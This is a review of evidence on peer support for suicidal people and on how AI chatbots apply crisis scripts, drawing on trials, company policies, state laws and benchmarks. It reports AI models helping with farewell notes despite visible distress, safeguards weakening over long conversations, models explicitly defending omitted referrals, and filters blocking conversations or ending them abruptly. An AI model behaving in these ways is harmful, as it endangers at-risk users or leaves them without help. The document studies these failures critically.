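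Some of Mead and Hilton's supporting claims are weaker. They write that most people have felt suicidal, but Smith and colleagues cite an Australian estimate that 16.7% of people have suicidal thoughts in their lifetime. Mead and Hilton's argument also does not carry over to safety plans. In one study summarised by Smith and colleagues, emergency department patients wrote more complete, higher-quality safety plans with peers than with other staff, though they liked both equally. A supporter can still turn a plan into a contract by refusing to talk until the person fills it in.

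### Safety as something two people negotiate

Mead and Hilton think the word "safety" has come to mean managing risk. They use it to mean feeling "comfortable, supported, and connected enough" to get through something very emotional. By this definition, the supporter can feel unsafe too, and both people have to work out together what each can bear.

Preferably, the person and their peer supporter plan together before a crisis. They talk about how each has come to understand their own experiences, what has helped, and what has kept them stuck. They ask questions that a risk assessment leaves out, such as how other people would describe the person in a crisis. Each then says what they could and could not tolerate. The person may believe that she has no control over her behaviour during a crisis, and her supporter may answer that it is hard to stay with someone who is frightening them. They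 agree on what each will do if that happens. Afterwards, they discuss what they learned and revise the plan.

Their main example is Chris Crocker, a young man with a long history of hospital stays for psychosis, who wanted to get through his next episode without hospital or more medication. He made a plan of this kind with a peer respite. When the episode came, his doctor warned that refusing more medication could lead to involuntary treatment and that he was too vulnerable to go through the episode among peers. He went to the respite anyway. He stayed awake for four days talking to people with similar experiences, spent several more catching up on sleep, and left after nine days without forced treatment or extra medication. He later went back to school and wrote about the experience.

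If there is no plan, the supporter has to negotiate with someone already in crisis. Mead and Hilton ask the supporter to listen to the person's account without correcting it, and to notice when fear is making either of them want to take control. The two then agree on how to be together so that both feel safe, and try to reach a shared understanding of the crisis without either imposing their own.

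They describe a woman whose voices told her she was a horrible mother and should kill herself before she harmed her children further. Hospital doctors had suggested that she might be too fragile to be a parent and, when she resisted medication, that they might commit her. A peer, again apparently Mead, listened, then wondered aloud with her why people blame single mothers for neglect if they work and for abusing the system if they don't. The peer told her that hospital staff had once said much the same about her own parenting, and that it had almost killed her until she realised her children were part of what kept her alive. The two cried together. A week later the woman was at home, with the peer and another single mother supporting her.

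The peer shared her story late in this conversation and in response to something the woman had said, unlike Fred in his first attempt. The story also offered something general reassurance could not have, because the peer had heard the same verdict and still had her children.

Mead and Hilton chose the paper's examples of peer support, however, and none ends badly. Crocker's doctor was being reasonable, since several nights without sleep can make psychosis worse, and one good outcome does not show that the risk was small. The larger gap is that Mead and Hilton explain how to begin a negotiation but not what a supporter should do if it fails and the person is about to attempt suicide. Their definition of safety is little help then, because someone can feel comfortable and connected and still intend to die.

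Mead and Hilton also want researchers to spend time inside services and study how relationships and beliefs change, rather than mostly counting symptoms as clinical studies do. A person whose symptoms have eased may feel numb from medication and still think of themselves as a mental patient. Research of this kind would help explain what peer support does for people, but researchers would need to count deaths to find out whether peer support prevents them.

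### What the trials of peer support show

The broadest summary is Cooper, Saunders and colleagues (2024), *The effectiveness, implementation, and experiences of peer support approaches for mental health*, an umbrella review of 35 other reviews, drawing on 426 studies. It covers paid peer workers, so it provides little evidence on mutual aid or volunteer groups, and it excludes automated "peers". Only one of the 35 reviews was about people experiencing suicidality. Cooper and colleagues rated 34 of the 35 as low or critically low in quality.

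The reviews that pooled trial results mostly found small gains in how people rated their own recovery, of about 0.15 to 0.3 standard deviations. A gain of 0.2 means that about 58% of people with peer support would do better than the average person without it, compared with 50% if peer support had no effect. Several reviews found similar gains in hope, but the two that looked only at group support did not. Results for symptoms were mixed. Peer support reduced depression around childbirth by nearly 0.4 standard deviations, but in other populations the pooled results showed no effect on depression by the end of the support.

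The one high-quality review, of people with schizophrenia and similar conditions, found no clear effect of peer support on recovery or hope. Its averages slightly favoured peer support, but each came from only two or three trials, so the review is better evidence that the effect is uncertain than that peer support doesn't work.

A table in the umbrella review wrongly describes one pooled result for hospital admissions as a significant reduction. The estimate is a 14% lower risk, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 34% reduction to a 13% increase. Gillard, Bremner and colleagues (2022), in *Peer support for discharge from inpatient mental health care*, cite the same estimate, from five trials and 497 people, and correctly call it non-significant.

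Gillard and colleagues then ran a larger trial, ENRICH. They recruited 590 psychiatric inpatients in England who had been in hospital at least once before in the previous two years. Half were offered a peer worker, who met them on the ward and then for four months after discharge. Within a year, 47% of the peer support group had been readmitted, compared with 50% of the others. The adjusted risk ratio was 0.97 (confidence interval 0.82 to 1.14). Serious adverse events, about half of them life-threatening self-harm, were about equally common in the two groups (34 and 33). Gillard and colleagues concluded that services should not introduce peer support in order to reduce readmissions.

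An earlier English trial had a better result. In 2018 Sonia Johnson and colleagues reported on 441 people leaving the care of mental health crisis teams. Half worked with a peer worker on a recovery workbook, setting goals, listing early warning signs and planning how to stay well. The rest received the workbook by post. Over the following year 29% of the first group returned to acute care, compared with 38% of the second, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. The two trials may have had different results because they studied different people at different points in their care, or because the workbook sessions had a more definite task than ENRICH's meetings, which concentrated on linking people to support in their community. Chance could also explain why the results differed.

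Readmission is also an awkward measure of peer support, because it counts someone who asks to go into hospital early, on their own terms, as a failure, just like someone the police bring in. ENRICH did not measure empowerment or self-rated recovery, which are closer to what peer supporters aim for.

The UPSIDES trial did measure outcomes of this kind. Puschner, Nakku and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of peer support for people with severe mental health conditions*, recruited 615 people at six sites in Germany, Uganda, Tanzania, Israel and India. Half received peer support straight away and half went on a waiting list. Hope, empowerment and two of the three parts of a social inclusion scale (isolation and acceptance) improved more in the group that received support straight away. The total score on that scale was the trial's main outcome, and the difference between the groups narrowly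 missed statistical significance. Stage of recovery and social functioning did not improve.

Among people who attended at least three sessions, the effect on total social inclusion was significant, at 0.18 (interval 0.02 to 0.34). The analysis compared monthly rates of change, so this probably amounts to about one and a half points over eight months on a scale from 16 to 64. People who keep attending may differ from those who stop, and participants rated themselves knowing which group they were in. Even so, the pattern is consistent with the better results in the umbrella review. Peer support seems to make people somewhat more hopeful and less alone, but has much less effect on whether they return to hospital.

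### How few studies count attempts or deaths

Very few researchers have checked whether hope and belonging protect people from suicide. Smith and colleagues classed 37 of their 59 papers as related to suicide, but they used the category broadly, including a group for people who hear voices and a course for relatives of people with mental illness. The papers mainly report satisfaction. Smith and colleagues do not count how many measured suicide attempts or deaths, but their summaries of the 37 papers' findings include no rates for either.

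The papers are also vague about what the peers did. More than half of the 59 do not mention involving people with lived experience in designing the service or the research, and only four mention supervision by another peer. Some programmes trained peers in motivational interviewing, which Smith and colleagues regard as inconsistent with mutuality because it makes the peer a kind of informal clinician. Disappointing results from such a programme might therefore apply only to a diluted form of peer support.

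The best direct evidence comes from a trial published after their search ended. *Peer Support Intervention for Suicide Prevention Among High-Risk Adults in Michigan* (Pfeiffer, Abraham and colleagues, 2025) tested a programme called PREVAIL with 455 adults admitted to hospital with suicidal thoughts or after a suicide attempt. About nine in ten had attempted suicide at some point. All of them received their usual care, and the research team contacted them within 72 hours of discharge. Half were also offered three months of support from a certified peer specialist who had been suicidal.

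Participants read short autobiographies of the available peers and chose one. Before the pandemic, they typically met once a week somewhere like a coffee shop, and after it began they met by phone or video. They talked about how things were going and about hope, relationships and coping with distress. The peer asked about suicidal thoughts at every meeting. If the participant reported any, the peer followed a script to decide whether to involve an on-call clinician. PREVAIL therefore tested peer support that included a clinical risk procedure, and Pfeiffer and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure and the audio recording of meetings may have affected the relationship between peer and participant.

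| Result at six months | Peer support | Usual care with follow-up contact |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide attempts, including deaths | 24 of 161 (14.9%) | 28 of 163 (17.2%) |
| Deaths by suicide | 2 | 0 |
| Average score for suicidal thoughts (0 to 38) | 4.9, from 22.0 at the start | 4.3, from 22.7 at the start |

None of the differences in suicide attempts or suicidal thoughts was statistically significant. The attempts include ones that the person broke off or someone else interrupted. Both people who died did so within three weeks of discharge. They had met their peer only once, while still in hospital, and had not answered later efforts to reach them. Because they had barely begun the programme, their deaths are very weak evidence about its effects.

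Pfeiffer and colleagues report an adjusted odds ratio of 1.00 for attempts, with an interval of 0.91 to 1.09, which would rule out all but a small effect. That interval is implausibly narrow for a trial in which 52 people attempted suicide. A simple calculation from the raw numbers gives an odds ratio of 0.84 and an interval of about 0.47 to 1.53, so peer support could have cut the odds of an attempt by about half or raised them by about half. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall from 36% to 22%, a much larger effect than most forms of support could be expected to have, and only 62% of participants completed the six-month assessment.

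The interview results were more favourable. Of 132 people who discussed the programme, 64 said it had made them less suicidal or less likely to make an attempt, and nobody said it had made this worse. One valued knowing someone for whom life "actually did get better". But suicidal thoughts fell just as steeply in the comparison group, so people may have credited their peer with an improvement that would have happened anyway. A few had bad experiences. One participant blamed a relapse partly on unpleasant exchanges with a peer. Another said that losing the peer when the three months ended had contributed to a serious attempt, so services that offer suicidal people a close relationship need to plan for how it ends.

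More trials of the same programme are planned or under way. *Study protocol for an adaptive, multi-arm, multi-stage (MAMS) randomised controlled trial* describes a British trial in which National Health Service peer workers deliver it by phone or video. *Testing the use of VA peer specialists to prevent veteran suicide*, a registry entry for a trial with 306 American veterans, cites "small improvements" in preliminary findings from the civilian trial, but the published results do not support that claim. *A Recovery-Oriented Suicide Prevention Program Led by Peer Specialists for Veterans* describes a pilot trial of a separate programme, SUPPORT, which peer specialists and veterans with serious mental illness helped to develop. The pilot will measure the severity of suicidal thoughts. None of these trials tests an Alternatives to Suicide group or a peer respite, where working without a risk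 script is a large part of the purpose.

### Risk detection inside a peer chat

Supportiv, an American company, runs anonymous peer group chats. A user answers the question "What's your struggle?" and software places them in a live chat with up to four others who have similar problems. A trained human moderator leads the chat, and an AI model alerts the moderator when a message suggests suicidal thoughts.

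Shukla, Balaji and colleagues (2026), all of whom work or have worked for Supportiv, analysed 169,181 of these chats from 2024 in *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support*. They counted 14,401 cases in which someone disclosed suicidal thoughts, and classed 5,472 of these as active. They report the 14,401 cases as 3.19% of chats, but they divided by 449,946 visits, and a single chat has several visitors. If each case came from a different chat, the share would be about 8.5%.

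The model flagged 87.5% of the cases that moderators identified and missed 1,799. It also raised 14,735 alerts that moderators did not act on, more than half of all its alerts. When a person reads each alert, a false alarm takes a few seconds of their attention. If every alert had automatically triggered a crisis script, thousands of people who were not suicidal would have received one. The accuracy figures depend on the moderators' judgements, which were not independent of the model because moderators could see its alerts.

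In active cases, moderators asked the user "Do you want to kill yourself right now?" an average of 71 seconds after the alert. If the answer is unclear, the moderator asks whether the user can commit to staying safe for the next 24 hours. Users who say yes to the first question, or won't commit in answer to the second, leave the group for a page of links to crisis lines and emergency services. On average, they left about four minutes after the moderator's last question, and the moderator and other users often kept talking to them until then.

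Shukla and colleagues report that people who had suicidal thoughts but denied immediate intent grew less distressed during the chats, at about the same rate as people without such thoughts. Their depression scores fell by 26%. Users who saw someone else disclose suicidal thoughts also improved, which slightly eases the fear that such talk spreads in a group. However, an AI model produced these scores from the users' messages, and nobody followed up with the users after the chat. The analysis also included only conversations that began with a high score for the emotion being measured, so scores would probably have fallen somewhat regardless of what anyone wrote.

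The study is reasonable evidence that a peer chat can detect risk quickly without stopping every conversation in which suicide comes up. It is much weaker evidence about people in the greatest danger. Shukla and colleagues left the active cases out of the emotional results because the referral had cut off the chat, and they do not know whether anyone who reached the page of links contacted a crisis service. The 24-hour question also works as a safety contract, and a user who has seen someone else disappear from the group after answering it honestly has the same reason to lie as the woman who called the hotline.

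## What crisis scripts make AI assistants do

At Supportiv, a human moderator reads each alert and talks with the user before referring them elsewhere. When someone tells a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT that they want to die, software usually handles the whole response within seconds. The crisis script is the fixed part of that response. It can be a referral added to a conversation that continues, or a hard stop, which replaces or ends the conversation.

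Search engines have offered crisis hotline numbers for more than a decade, according to *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for a workshop that the nonprofit Partnership on AI held at OpenAI's New York offices in March 2026. Unlike a search engine, which shows the number once, a chatbot keeps replying, so its developer also has to decide what happens in the rest of the conversation.

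Saltz and Leibowicz divide these decisions into three layers. The model layer covers how a company trains the model to reply. The product layer is the app around the model, including its banners, buttons and settings. The policy layer covers the rules for automated and human review, including when to tell anyone outside the conversation.

### From a message to a crisis response

Suppose a student is using an assistant to revise for an exam and writes that everyone would be better off without them. The model may respond to this as a sign of risk, because its developer trained it to do so and it processes the message along with the rest of the conversation. A separate classifier, a program that only scores text for risk, may also flag the message. Anthropic runs a suicide and self-harm classifier for Claude. OpenAI also uses classifiers to block ChatGPT replies that break its safety rules,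 according to *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). Some harmful replies had still got through, usually because the classifier underestimated how serious they were.

Detection depends on how much text the system considers. A request for help with a goodbye letter to a flatmate could come from someone who is moving out, and only earlier messages would suggest that it is a suicide note. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly, but most were too willing to help with farewell notes and similar tasks when the user's distress should have been apparent. The company Mpathic found a similar weakness in six models, using 300 role plays designed by clinicians,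 each 10 to 15 turns long. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), the models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when risk was subtle or developed slowly.

Signs of risk can also be spread over several conversations. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced safety summaries, short factual notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in a later chat. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes them as narrow in scope, temporary and separate from ordinary memory, but gives no retention period. In the company's tests of suicide and self-harm cases, safe responses improved by 50% in long single conversations and by 39% across separate ones. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so it is unclear how many responses were still unsafe. If the 50% is a relative gain, it could mean a rise from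 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

Even if an assistant detected suicidal talk perfectly, it could not predict who will attempt suicide. Past attempts and self-harm are the strongest predictors, and an assistant usually has no record of them. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a founder of the first US suicide prevention centre, who estimated that three or four of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide within a couple of years. Most people who are shown a crisis script would therefore have survived without it.

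Once the system detects a risk, the model writes its reply. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to acknowledge the person's feelings, refuse to give self-harm instructions and direct them to help. It refers people to 988 in the United States, Samaritans in Britain, and findahelpline.com, a directory of helplines, elsewhere. The app may add its own banner with a crisis number. The student might then see a sympathetic question from the model with a helpline beneath it, or only the helpline if the app uses a hard stop.

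An app can also stop the conversation at the wrong moment. In *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a filter caused one model to return no text in 7.5% of simulated crisis conversations. The filter blocked 34.2% of conversations in which the user was becoming more agitated, but only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. A test that counted only harmful replies would have scored the blocked conversations as successes.

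When a user tells a chatbot they are in crisis, usually nobody else finds out. In August 2025, OpenAI said human reviewers could refer imminent threats against other people to the police, but that it was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that sent self-harm cases to the police or connected users directly to a person, so active rescue was not part of these companies' published practice. A suicidal user who feared a police visit had less reason to hide their thoughts from a chatbot than from some crisis lines, but the chatbot could not send help if they lost consciousness.

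### How five companies' apps respond

Saltz and Leibowicz compared companies' public documents in February 2026. The following month, Cantor, Huang and colleagues tested how five companies' products behaved, in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (2026). They sent 30 suicide-related questions to each company's app, 100 times per question. They then sent the same questions to the models through an application programming interface (API), which other companies use to build the models into their own products. The table shows how often the apps and models gave specific guidance when a user said they were having suicidal thoughts and asked for advice.

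| Company and chatbot | Documented approach, February 2026 | Direct answers in the app | Direct answers through the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Empathic replies, grounding exercises and helplines | 95% | 100% |
| Anthropic, Claude | A classifier triggers a crisis banner; automated audits look for sycophancy | 100% | 98% |
| Google, Gemini | Redirects high-risk prompts to crisis resources without continuing the conversation | 91% | 97% |
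| Meta, Llama | A self-harm filter that outside developers can choose to use | 90% | 100% |
| xAI, Grok | Bans promoting self-harm; shares crisis resources, reportedly inconsistently | 0% | 100% |

The product layer can greatly change how a model responds to suicidal users. Grok answered them every time through the API but never in the app. The app did give advice every time when the user was worried about a suicidal friend.

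Cantor and colleagues counted a reply as direct if it gave specific guidance, so the high figures for the other apps don't show that they carried on a conversation. One of the paper's examples of a direct reply consists entirely of crisis numbers and encouragement to talk to someone. In an example of an indirect reply, the app declines to help and names the International Association for Suicide Prevention. Both are crisis scripts, and the main difference is that the indirect one starts with a refusal. Gemini's 91% is therefore compatible with Google's policy of redirecting the user.

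Every app except Grok's answered directly much less often when the user asked whether suicide might be justified and added that they felt they had run out of options. ChatGPT answered directly in 34% of trials, Gemini in 52%, and Claude, Llama and Grok in 3% each. Through the API, Claude answered directly 77% of the time and Grok 94%. Refusing to debate the question may be wise, but the user has also disclosed despair, and the figures don't show whether the apps responded to that.

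Companies also have different rules for young people. Anthropic restricts Claude to adults, while xAI allows people to use Grok from age 13. OpenAI has separate protections for teenagers and can alert parents with linked accounts when their teenager shows signs of acute distress.

### What the Model Spec and Claude's constitution ask for

A model specification is a developer's written account of how its model should behave. In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gave instructions for self-harm as an example of "a direct conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm". The model should normally follow a user's instructions, but for some categories of request it must refuse or give only the safe part of an answer. That month OpenAI also made explicit that the model should support users' real-world relationships and pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. For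 users under 18, OpenAI wants the model to take extra care with self-harm and with requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. Both would apply to the 12-year-old who wants no adult to know.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganised the specification around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A peer supporter could accept that definition, but harm minimisation includes firm safety boundaries, and the two values conflict when a suicidal user refuses a referral.

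Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should point people to emergency services or give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk, and businesses using Claude can't remove this requirement. A user who only wants to vent can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help, provided there are no signs of risk. In the survey by Ajmani and colleagues, one person gave up because the chatbot kept recommending a helpline. This option would suit that person, as long as Claude could tell they were not in danger.

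### ChatGPT's trusted contact

Since May 2026, adult ChatGPT users have been able to name another adult whom OpenAI may alert if the user seems to be at serious risk of self-harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the process. The user adds someone in the settings, and that person has a week to accept. If automated monitoring later detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, ideally within an hour. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message by email, text or the app.

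The message OpenAI sends to a user's trusted contact gives a general reason and no transcript. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT adds 'Trusted Contacts' for an extra layer of safety* reproduces an example, in which OpenAI tells the contact that the user "discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern". OpenAI also asks the contact to reach out and links to guidance on what to say. ChatGPT still suggests crisis lines or emergency services where appropriate.

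Like the advance plans that people write while they are well, the feature lets the user agree beforehand and choose the contact, which matters to someone whose partner or parent is the source of the distress. ChatGPT also warns the user before any alert goes out, so they can speak to the contact first. But the user does not write down their own warning signs or decide what the message will say. They can remove the contact at any time, though the announcement describes no way to cancel an alert that reviewers are already considering.

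Human review is worth the delay because an unnecessary alert does more harm than an unnecessary banner, which only takes up part of a screen. A friend who gets the alert learns that the user has been talking about suicide, and the user can't take that back. But an hour is a long time if someone is about to act, so the alert can't replace a crisis line or an ambulance.

The feature only helps people who have set it up. NPR looked for it in September 2026 and found it hard to locate (Chatterjee, 2026, *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*). Chatterjee also warns that setting it up could be difficult for someone in crisis. The option is in the settings menu and does nothing until the other person accepts, so a user who first looks for it on a bad night may not benefit from it that night. OpenAI could offer it during an ordinary conversation, when people have time to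 choose someone and explain the request.

### What California and New York require

New York's AI companion law took effect in November 2025, and California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. Both require companies that operate companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers the user to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. New York also requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect such expressions. California makes companies publish their protocols and, from July 2027, report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referral notices they issued each year.

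In California, anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

The laws can also cover products that aren't sold as companions. California's definition covers systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. Its exemptions include chatbots used only for customer service and some video game characters. ChatGPT and Claude probably fall within the definition, because they can remember earlier conversations and many people use them for emotional support.

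New York's narrower definition covers only systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Following the peer support literature by asking users more about how they feel would bring an assistant closer to this definition. That would be a poor reason to avoid asking, since the assistant can make the required referral and still ask further questions.

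Continuing a conversation after a referral appears to satisfy both laws, because each requires a notice and neither requires the company to end the conversation. California's law does give companies some reason to end it, though. The protocol must prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, which the law does not define, and the annual report must describe how the company prohibits responses about suicidal ideation. A cautious lawyer could take this to mean that the chatbot shouldn't discuss suicide at all. A more plausible reading is that the law bans encouragement and instructions, since a chatbot can hardly respond to a suicidal person without mentioning suicide.

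In 2025, Illinois barred companies from using AI to provide therapy. In *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, a page on an app maker's website, Moen (2026) counts three states with laws on how chatbots respond to suicidal users, two of which require a crisis protocol.

### How often assistants refer people

In an October 2026 study, Cantor and colleagues looked at the 11 questions that clinicians had rated as most dangerous to answer, nearly all of them about the lethality of suicide methods. When the apps answered these questions directly, 73.9% of the answers referred the user to a crisis line or a mental health professional, compared with 64.4% of direct answers through the API.

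These percentages leave out every reply in which a chatbot refused or deflected, so they don't show how often the chatbots referred people overall. A better measure of how often things went wrong is the share of all replies to the 11 questions that gave a direct answer without any referral. Calculated from the study's counts, that share was about 6% for the apps and about 18% through the API.

For the six most dangerous questions, the apps answered directly in 4.6% of trials and the API in 24.8%. Gemini's app gave 86 of the apps' 138 direct answers, and Claude's gave none. People can use the API without knowing it, for example by talking to a video game character that runs on one of these models. The game's developer may have added safeguards, but nothing in the model guarantees this. Cantor and colleagues tested the API without a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer normally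 gives a model), so real products probably fall between the API and app results.

The study used single messages, and the apps have probably changed since March. An older AI model sorted the replies. It agreed with human coders on 96.3% of a sample of 300, but on only 90% of the replies to high-risk questions, where mistakes matter most.

*DistressBench* covers conversations in which a user is in crisis, many of them with several turns. Rein and colleagues, most of whom work for Scale AI, ran 718 conversations written by clinicians and crisis counsellors through 25 models, then checked each final reply against a list of actions that clinicians wanted. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one action involving outside help, such as naming a particular crisis service. This rate ranged from 15.9% for the best model to 69.6% for the worst.

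A model that misses one action may still offer help. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the incomplete conversations. In 94.5% of them the model offered some route to another person, and in 77% it named a crisis line or emergency service. In the other 5.5% it offered no route, which is roughly 2% of all the conversations where the model recognised the crisis. In 21% of the multi-turn cases examined, the model had suggested a route earlier but left it out of the final reply. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the user needs the suggestion repeated.

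TIME's article from the same month, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), appears to cover *DistressBench*, not Cantor and colleagues' comparison of apps and APIs. Nix describes chatbots that are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources. This matches *DistressBench*'s main finding, whereas Cantor and colleagues did not measure whether chatbots spotted distress. The two studies are easy to confuse because the comparison came out the same day as the article. The headline makes the result sound worse than it is, since most of the incomplete replies did offer a way to reach someone.

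*DistressBench* tested models without their apps, which might have displayed a helpline banner even when the model's reply named no helpline. It also tested no models from xAI, whose app gave the least direct help in Cantor's study. Neither study can establish a referral rate for real users, who write differently from test authors.

Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* describes an October 2025 study in which general assistants failed to refer simulated teenagers to appropriate resources in about 25% of conversations, and companion chatbots did worse. By September 2026, every conversation that Nepal and colleagues simulated included a referral. The tests differ too much to measure a trend, but referrals seem to have become more common.

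Banners can also be unreliable. *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that when researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested OpenAI's health product soon after its launch in January 2026, its crisis alerts appeared inconsistently, even when users described specific plans to harm themselves. Moen mentions a consumer health chatbot, probably the same one, that showed its banner in only 4 of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts.

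### The case for scripts

Defenders of crisis scripts point out that a student who was exaggerating may be annoyed to get a helpline number, but someone who is about to attempt suicide may die if the assistant doesn't give them one. A company with hundreds of millions of users will make both kinds of mistake, and it is reasonable to accept a great many unnecessary referrals to prevent one death.

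The chatbot may also be the only place where someone has mentioned suicide. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. After Sophie's death, her mother said she had attributed her daughter's anxiety and poor sleep to job hunting. If they had known, her friend could have gone to see her and her therapist could have called the next day.

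An AI assistant can't see the person, tell whether they have stopped replying because they fell asleep, or check on them in the morning. One argument is that a helper who can't follow up has a duty to direct the person to someone who can. Someone whom Saltz and Leibowicz consulted suggested treating chatbots as "gatekeepers", the name that suicide prevention programmes give to ordinary people trained to ask about suicide, persuade the person to accept help and refer them. In that role, a chatbot would need to make referrals as well as listen.

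Leaving the referral to the model's judgement is also risky, because safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT might name a hotline when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. A separate classifier can keep applying the same rule even if the model has started to agree with the user that things are hopeless.

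Models may also favour replies that leave out a referral. Rein and colleagues showed models one of their own incomplete replies beside one that included the missing item, and asked which was better to send. When the missing item was a source of help, 39.4% of the models' written explanations contained an explicit defence of leaving it out. The models may sometimes have been right, but a fixed rule avoids relying on their judgement when a life may be at stake.

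The tendency of safeguards to weaken in long conversations is also the best argument for a hard stop. If a model becomes less reliable the longer a suicidal user talks to it, ending the conversation prevents a dangerous reply later on, whereas a banner would not. This argument becomes weaker as safeguards in long conversations improve, and OpenAI reports large gains. The other arguments support a compulsory referral, but not ending the conversation.

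A fixed rule is also easier to audit. A regulator can send an app the same message a hundred times and count how often a crisis number appears. If someone dies, their family can find out whether the app showed the notice its developer had promised. Good judgement is much harder to inspect. When Rein and colleagues asked clinicians to label the safety of individual turns in a conversation, the clinicians agreed barely more often than chance, and the researchers abandoned that measure. But auditing a fixed rule can only establish whether the notice appeared. California's annual reports will likewise include the number of referrals but not whether anyone used them.

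## Where crisis scripts and peer support principles conflict

A crisis script can involve up to six actions, and peer support principles rule out only some of them. For example, a user who resents seeing a helpline number in every reply may not have minded it the first time.

| What the assistant or company does | Relevant peer principle | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Offers a helpline | Set out the options and let the person choose | No |
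| Repeats the offer after a refusal | Support choice, but raise difficult issues honestly | Only if nothing has changed since the refusal |
| Ends the conversation | Decide together what would help | Yes |
| Monitors messages for risk without saying so | Set clear expectations | Yes, until the company tells users |
| Refuses information about suicide methods | Be honest and direct | No, if it explains why and keeps talking |
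| Contacts someone without consent | Keep support voluntary and speak up against coercion | Yes |

Chatbots differ widely in how long they keep recommending outside help after a user refuses it. Nepal and colleagues simulated conversations in which the user turned down every referral, up to ten times. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first. Newer versions stopped sooner than older ones in all five product lines where the researchers tested both.

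A peer supporter would want to know why the person had refused help. Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to get help, only 173 (2%) asked what was stopping them. The chatbots that gave up soonest were the most likely to present themselves as the user's support. Claude Opus 5 answered one refusal with "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere", though it also asked about the user's safety. An assistant can't keep that promise by turning up the next day, as a friend could. The simulated user's refusals followed a fixed script whatever the chatbot asked, so the test can't show whether asking about barriers would have helped.

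Transparency allows monitoring only if users know about it. Early in a personal conversation, an assistant could tell users that software checks for signs of suicide risk, what happens if it finds any, and whether a person may read the messages. Ni and Yang (2025) propose a notice of this kind in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, but their sample wording mentions only "safety rules to keep us safe" and leaves out who might read the messages. A fuller notice would lead some people to say less, but people who find out about the monitoring during a crisis may stop talking altogether.

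An assistant can refuse to describe suicide methods and still follow peer support principles. Mutuality lets a supporter say no, and "I won't help with that, because I don't want you to die" is honest and direct. The assistant departs from those principles if it also refuses to talk about why the person asked. Someone who has already hurt themselves and asks how serious it is needs an emergency number in the first line of the reply.

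### The argument that scripts leave people less safe

Critics of crisis scripts can make a stronger claim than that scripts are unkind:

1. People in crisis often do not follow a bare referral.
2. A hard stop can feel like rejection.
3. Fear of active rescue discourages people from disclosing suicidal thoughts.
4. So crisis scripts can leave people less safe than they would otherwise be.

The conclusion depends on what the script replaces. A helpline number added to a continuing conversation replaces nothing, so people who ignore it are no worse off, unless it annoys them into leaving. The argument therefore applies mainly to hard stops and active rescue without consent.

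### How many people follow a referral

Good evidence suggests that people often ignore bare referrals. None of the 53 people Ajmani and colleagues surveyed had contacted a helpline after talking to a chatbot. Nepal and colleagues cite research in which only a minority of people who saw crisis line details while searching online about suicide called the line.

*Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* tested an automated tool that encouraged people at risk of suicide to use crisis resources. In the follow-up survey, nobody reported using one. In separate daily surveys, three participants each reported using one once, and only one of them had definitely called a crisis line. However, 59 participants opened the list of resources a total of 312 times, and on 199 of those occasions they chose one to view.

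Participants were asked on 165 occasions why they had not used a resource. They said they didn't think it would help on 46% of those occasions, that they had handled things on their own on 42%, that it seemed like too much time and effort on 20%, and that they felt better without it on 15%. Some of these people may not have needed a crisis line that day, so low uptake doesn't always mean that a referral failed. The belief that calling wouldn't help is more worrying, because most people who call say it helped.

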